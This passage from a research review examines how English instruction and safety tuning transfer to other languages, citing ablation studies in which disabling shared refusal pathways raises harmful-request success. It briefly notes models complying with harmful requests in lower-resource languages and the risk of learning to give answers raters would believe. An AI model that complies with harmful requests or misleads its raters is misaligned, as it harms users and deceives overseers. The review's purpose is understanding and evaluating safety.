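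Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did. If shared features cause the transfer, larger models should need tuning in fewer languages. This fits Kew and colleagues' finding that the largest Llama 2 needed fewer tuning languages than the smallest.

### Shared parts for refusals

Refusals provide a more direct test, because researchers can disable part of a model and count how many harmful requests it then answers. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, did this in three steps:

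1. For each language, they found neurons that contributed strongly to refusing harmful requests but not to answering harmless ones.
2. They linked neurons in neighboring layers into pathways if the two were active together on harmful requests, or if changing one changed the other.
3. They called a pathway shared if it appeared both in English and in the other language.

They then disabled pathways by setting the neurons in them to the average activity seen on harmless prompts. The table shows the percentage of harmful non-English requests that succeeded on two tests.

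| Model and test | Unchanged | Random pathways disabled | All of the language's pathways disabled | Only shared pathways disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench-x | 31.4 | 31.2 | 60.3 | 52.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MultiJail | 43.9 | 41.1 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, AdvBench-x | 32.5 | 32.3 | 82.7 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, MultiJail | 43.9 | 44.1 | 77.4 | 79.0 |

Disabling the pathways shared with English made both models much less safe in other languages, while disabling the same number of random pathways made almost no difference. This is good evidence that refusals in different languages depend partly on the same components. In Qwen3, however, disabling only the shared pathways did more damage than disabling the full set that contains them, so the success rate is not a simple measure of how much of the refusal mechanism is left.

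*Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study, found a smaller effect. It looked at individual neurons in the attention layers, which move information between tokens. Disabling the safety neurons that other languages shared with English, less than 0.3% of all neurons, raised the success rate of harmful requests on AdvBench-x from 18.1% to 27.6% in Qwen3 8B and from 34.3% to 40.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. Disabling each language's full set of safety neurons raised the average success rate, which here included English, by 26 points in Qwen and 37 in Llama. Much of the refusal mechanism found in this study therefore seems to lie outside the shared neurons.

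If refusals transfer between languages through shared components, training those components should be especially effective. Miao and colleagues trained less than 1% of each model's parameters on harmful requests and refusals in English and other languages. The next table shows the percentage of harmful MultiJail requests that succeeded, averaged over languages, after training either the safety pathways or random pathways of the same size.

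| Model | Before training | Random pathways trained | Safety pathways trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.9 | 9.6 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 28.1 | 26.9 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9 | 9.0 | 5.0 |

Which pathways were trained mattered a great deal in Gemma and Qwen3 but much less in Llama, where training random pathways gave most of the benefit. A separate test on Gemma left one language at a time out of the training data. The success rate in the omitted language still fell, from an average of 10.1% to 3.9%. The remaining data covered several languages, so this is transfer from multilingual training rather than from English alone.

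### Evidence against a single shared mechanism

Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, studied Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 in eight languages. For each language, they picked the five features in each layer that best predicted a harmful answer and the five that best predicted a safe one. These features were most informative in the late layers, but the languages shared them mostly in the middle layers, especially in Llama and Gemma.

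English overlapped least with the other languages in the late layers. On a scale from 0 (no features in common) to 1 (identical sets), its overlap with any of them was at most 0.03 in Llama, 0.04 in Gemma and 0.13 in Qwen, while Arabic and Russian reached 0.52 in Qwen. This is hard to reconcile with Krasnodębska and colleagues' finding that English was the best source for refusal training. One possible reason is that the method samples only five features per layer, so it could miss much of a mechanism that two languages share.

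The experiment also showed that a change meant to affect only refusals can change the language of the answer, depending on the model. Replacing Vietnamese safety features with Chinese ones left Llama still answering in Vietnamese, but it reduced the share of Vietnamese lines in Qwen's answers by 61 percentage points.

Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*, tested where in the model the transfer of other skills succeeds or fails. They trained LoRA adapters for three chat models on a task in English and, separately, on the same task in another language. They then blended the two sets of parameters,

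θ(α) = (1 − α) θ_English + α θ_target,

and measured accuracy in the target language as α went from 0 to 1. If the English adapter does as well as the other one and no blend does much worse, the two have probably learned compatible solutions. This was mostly true for natural language inference and for finding answers in a passage, but not for math.

The math result comes from only four of the 27 combinations of model and language. In the other 23, training on the target language made the model worse at math, so there was no good adapter to compare with the English one. In the remaining four, training only the first or middle third of the layers on 500 target-language problems mostly removed the mismatch, while training only the last third helped least.

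If the middle third of the model's layers processes meaning, training it on 500 more English problems should help every language. After this training, average accuracy in the target languages rose from 46.8% to 47.8%, which could be chance. The experiment did not include training the first or last third on the same problems, so it can't show that training the middle layers helps more.

### What pretraining already taught

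According to the elicitation explanation, a pretrained model can already follow a French instruction but doesn't do so by default. The best evidence comes from Marchisio and colleagues' tests, in which a few worked examples in the prompt were enough to make the Command R base model answer in the right language almost every time. The prompt changed no parameters, so the model must already have been able to do this.

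The amount of pretraining text in a language also predicts much of how well tuning transfers to it. BLOOM's English-only tuning, for example, carried over to Russian but barely to Burmese, which was almost absent from the model's pretraining data. For Basque, adding ordinary Basque text helped far more than translating the instructions.

But exposure during pretraining can't fully explain the transfer, because the language of the tuning data matters even when the pretraining is the same. In the puzzle experiments by Dobler and colleagues, Swahili training raised Swahili scores almost twice as much as English training did. Either English training brought out only part of what the models could already do in Swahili, or Swahili training taught them something new.

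Elicitation also leaves Leike's question partly open. It explains why the model has a French skill to bring out, but not why English examples bring it out. They can do this only if the English and French skills have something in common inside the model.

Pretraining may create these shared representations. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) tests the theory that a model with limited capacity has to reuse neurons across languages instead of keeping a separate set for each. The study followed models through pretraining and found that neurons for the same concept in different languages emerged over time, with meaning concentrated in the middle layers. More text in a language could therefore improve both the model's skill in that language and the language's connection to English, which makes it hard to separate the elicitation and shared-representation explanations by comparing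 high- and low-resource languages.

### The simplest rule

In an online discussion of Leike's question, one participant was surprised that anyone found the result puzzling. They saw "following instructions" as a natural abstraction, a concept that many different learners would form because it captures a real pattern in the world. A model trained in English would learn that concept and could apply it in other languages, just as a system taught to drive red cars can also drive blue ones.

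The participant contrasted this with a known failure in a video game, where an agent learned to reach a coin that was always in the same place and still went there when the coin was gone. Reaching the coin and going to that place fit the agent's training equally well, whereas "follow instructions" seemed to be the only natural way to generalize from the English examples.

Another participant objected that the theory of natural abstractions consists of specific arguments, none of which obviously leads to this result. Calling the behavior natural might only name it without explaining it. The participant added that changing the language changes how the instruction is encoded, and that a model surely can't follow instructions in every possible code, so the fact that learning from English text works for German still needs an explanation.

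The reply was that the model could already write good German and translate it. A competent translator that learns to follow English instructions should also follow German ones, which leaves only the question of how language models learn to translate. The objector largely accepted this after realizing that the model had seen a lot of text in other languages. The first participant also wondered whether the whole argument was hindsight, since a failure to transfer might have been just as easy to explain.

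Later results count against the strong version of this reply. When Du and colleagues trained Qwen3.8 in English to judge the relevance of passages, its accuracy on that task fell sharply in Tamil but hardly changed in English, even though the model clearly understood the task in Tamil before this training. Miao and colleagues also show a model that correctly answered an ordinary question in a lower-resource language but complied with a harmful request in the same language. That is only one example, but it suggests that understanding a language does not guarantee that a model will refuse harmful requests in it.

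English instructions also have more than one natural extension, since they fit both "answer in English" and "answer in the user's language". Simplicity doesn't explain why the source language matters so much, either. "Refuse harmful requests" is the same rule in English and Latvian, yet Krasnodębska and colleagues found that refusals learned in English carried over far better than those learned in Latvian.

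### When two languages line up

Answering the objection about encodings requires a derivation, and Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, built a model small enough to allow one. They trained a one-layer network, without any translations, to do arithmetic in two artificial languages that shared no symbols. There were 113 numbers, and counting wrapped around from 112 to 0, like the hours on a clock.

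Addition alone doesn't reveal which symbol in one language matches which in the other. Suppose someone replaces every number with its double. Then 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 4 + 6 = 10, which is still correct. More generally, one can replace each number x being added with kx + δ and each answer x with kx + 2δ, because

(ka + δ) + (kb + δ) = k(a + b) + 2δ.

Since k can take 112 values (any number but 0) and δ can take 113, 12,656 ways of matching the symbols keep every sum correct.

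Other operations rule some of these out. In subtraction, a − a is always 0, which identifies the symbol for zero but no other. Taking the larger of two numbers identifies every symbol. For example, 57 is larger than 3, but doubling turns 3 into 6 and 57 into 1 (114 wraps around to 1), so the larger result now comes from 3.

The researchers then trained each network in one language to recognize whether an answer was a particular number, and tested it in the other language. This is a small version of English-only tuning. The table shows accuracy in percent, where guessing would give 50.

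| Operations learned first | Recognizing 0 in the other language | Recognizing 1 in the other language |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 49 | 49 |
| Subtraction | 85 | 49 |
| Addition and the larger of two numbers | 78 | 77 |

Transfer occurred only for numbers that the operations had uniquely identified. Yet even the networks that had learned only addition used nearly the same region of their hidden states for both languages. Transfer therefore requires both a shared region and similar representations of the same concept in the two languages.

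Real languages offer many more clues, including names, numerals, borrowed words, translated passages and the many relations between things in the world. Rare topics and low-resource languages offer fewer clues, so Riemenschneider and Frank expect weaker alignment there, which fits the weak transfer to such languages. However, their networks learned arithmetic, so it is still a conjecture that the same principle explains instruction-following.

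### Stray data in other languages

About 1% to 4% of the roughly 110,000 prompts in InstructGPT's post-training data, or 1,100 to 4,400, were in languages other than English. Even the low end is about 27 times the 40 examples that were enough to improve PaLM 2's chat in a later study by Shaham and colleagues.

However, that total covers every stage, and instruction tuning used only about 13,000 of the prompts. If the non-English share was the same at that stage, between 130 and 520 of them were in other languages. Divided evenly among the 36 languages the researchers listed, that is 4 to 14 per language. Even the lower figure roughly matches the three or four per language in Shaham and colleagues' smallest mixture.

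The frog story was therefore not a clean test of zero-shot transfer, because the training data included a small amount of French that could have helped. But it may not have. PaLM 2 already answered in the right language without the 40 examples, and adding them only made its answers better. Nobody has published a version of InstructGPT trained without the non-English prompts, so their effect is unknown.

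Later experiments rule out stray non-English text in the tuning data as the only cause. Dobler and colleagues generated their English puzzles with a program, so the prompts contained no accidental Swahili or Telugu, and training on the puzzles still improved results in every language tested. But Llama 2, tuned on Kew and colleagues' filtered English conversations, needed some Spanish before it chatted well in other languages. Stray text may therefore matter more for teaching a chat model to reply in the user's language than for improving its reasoning.

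Stray examples also can't fully explain the transfer, because those in Shaham and colleagues' data improved chat even in languages that the data left out. The training must therefore affect something the languages share.

### How the explanations fit together

Shared representations and elicitation are compatible and complementary explanations. Pretraining gives the model its skill in French and connects French to English. Tuning on English then changes a mechanism that both languages use. Simplicity could explain why training changes this shared mechanism instead of adding a separate rule for English, since changing an existing mechanism may lower the loss faster than building a new one. No experiment described here directly tests the simplicity explanation. A few stray examples in other languages could help with conventions that English data leaves open, such as which language to reply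 in.

This combined account also allows for transfer to fail. English training can change parts of the model that are specific to English, or damage parts that another language needs. Hong and colleagues proposed something similar for reward models, where training on English seemed to disturb the starting model's representations least. But the account is still too vague to predict which languages or skills transfer will fail for.

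A stronger test would train three copies of one base model on the same clean English instructions, updating only the early layers in one, the middle layers in another and the late layers in the third. It would then compare the gains in languages with different amounts of pretraining text. If shared representations are the main cause of the transfer, training the middle layers should help other languages most, relative to the gain in English. If the choice of layers makes no difference, but the gains are still larger in languages with more pretraining text, the results would support elicitation more than a particular shared location.

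### Inputs that people cannot judge

Training can improve a model's behavior on inputs that nobody labeled, sometimes almost as much as on labeled ones. This evidence supports part of Ouyang and colleagues' hope for supervising AI models.

People may be able to judge an input even if nobody has labeled it. A French request for a story has an English equivalent that an English-speaking rater could easily evaluate, and the model may represent the two in much the same way. A long technical argument that no rater can follow has no such equivalent. If transfer between languages depends on matching meanings, it is weak evidence of whether good behavior extends from easy questions to harder ones.

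Language confusion also shows that training can leave open which rule a model learns. Similarly, "give the correct answer" and "give the answer a rater would believe" lead to the same answers as long as raters can recognize mistakes. The two rules lead to different answers on questions that raters can't check, and success in French doesn't show which one a model has learned.

Researchers found the failures described here because someone could check the other language. Native speakers noticed that Llama 2 invented Russian words, and translated tests showed that Olmo 3.1's refusals were weaker outside English. Developers could practice anticipating failures they can't see by supervising a model only in English, predicting how it will behave in a language nobody on the team speaks, and then asking native speakers to grade its responses. This would measure how accurate their predictions are,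 but only on tasks that somebody can still judge.
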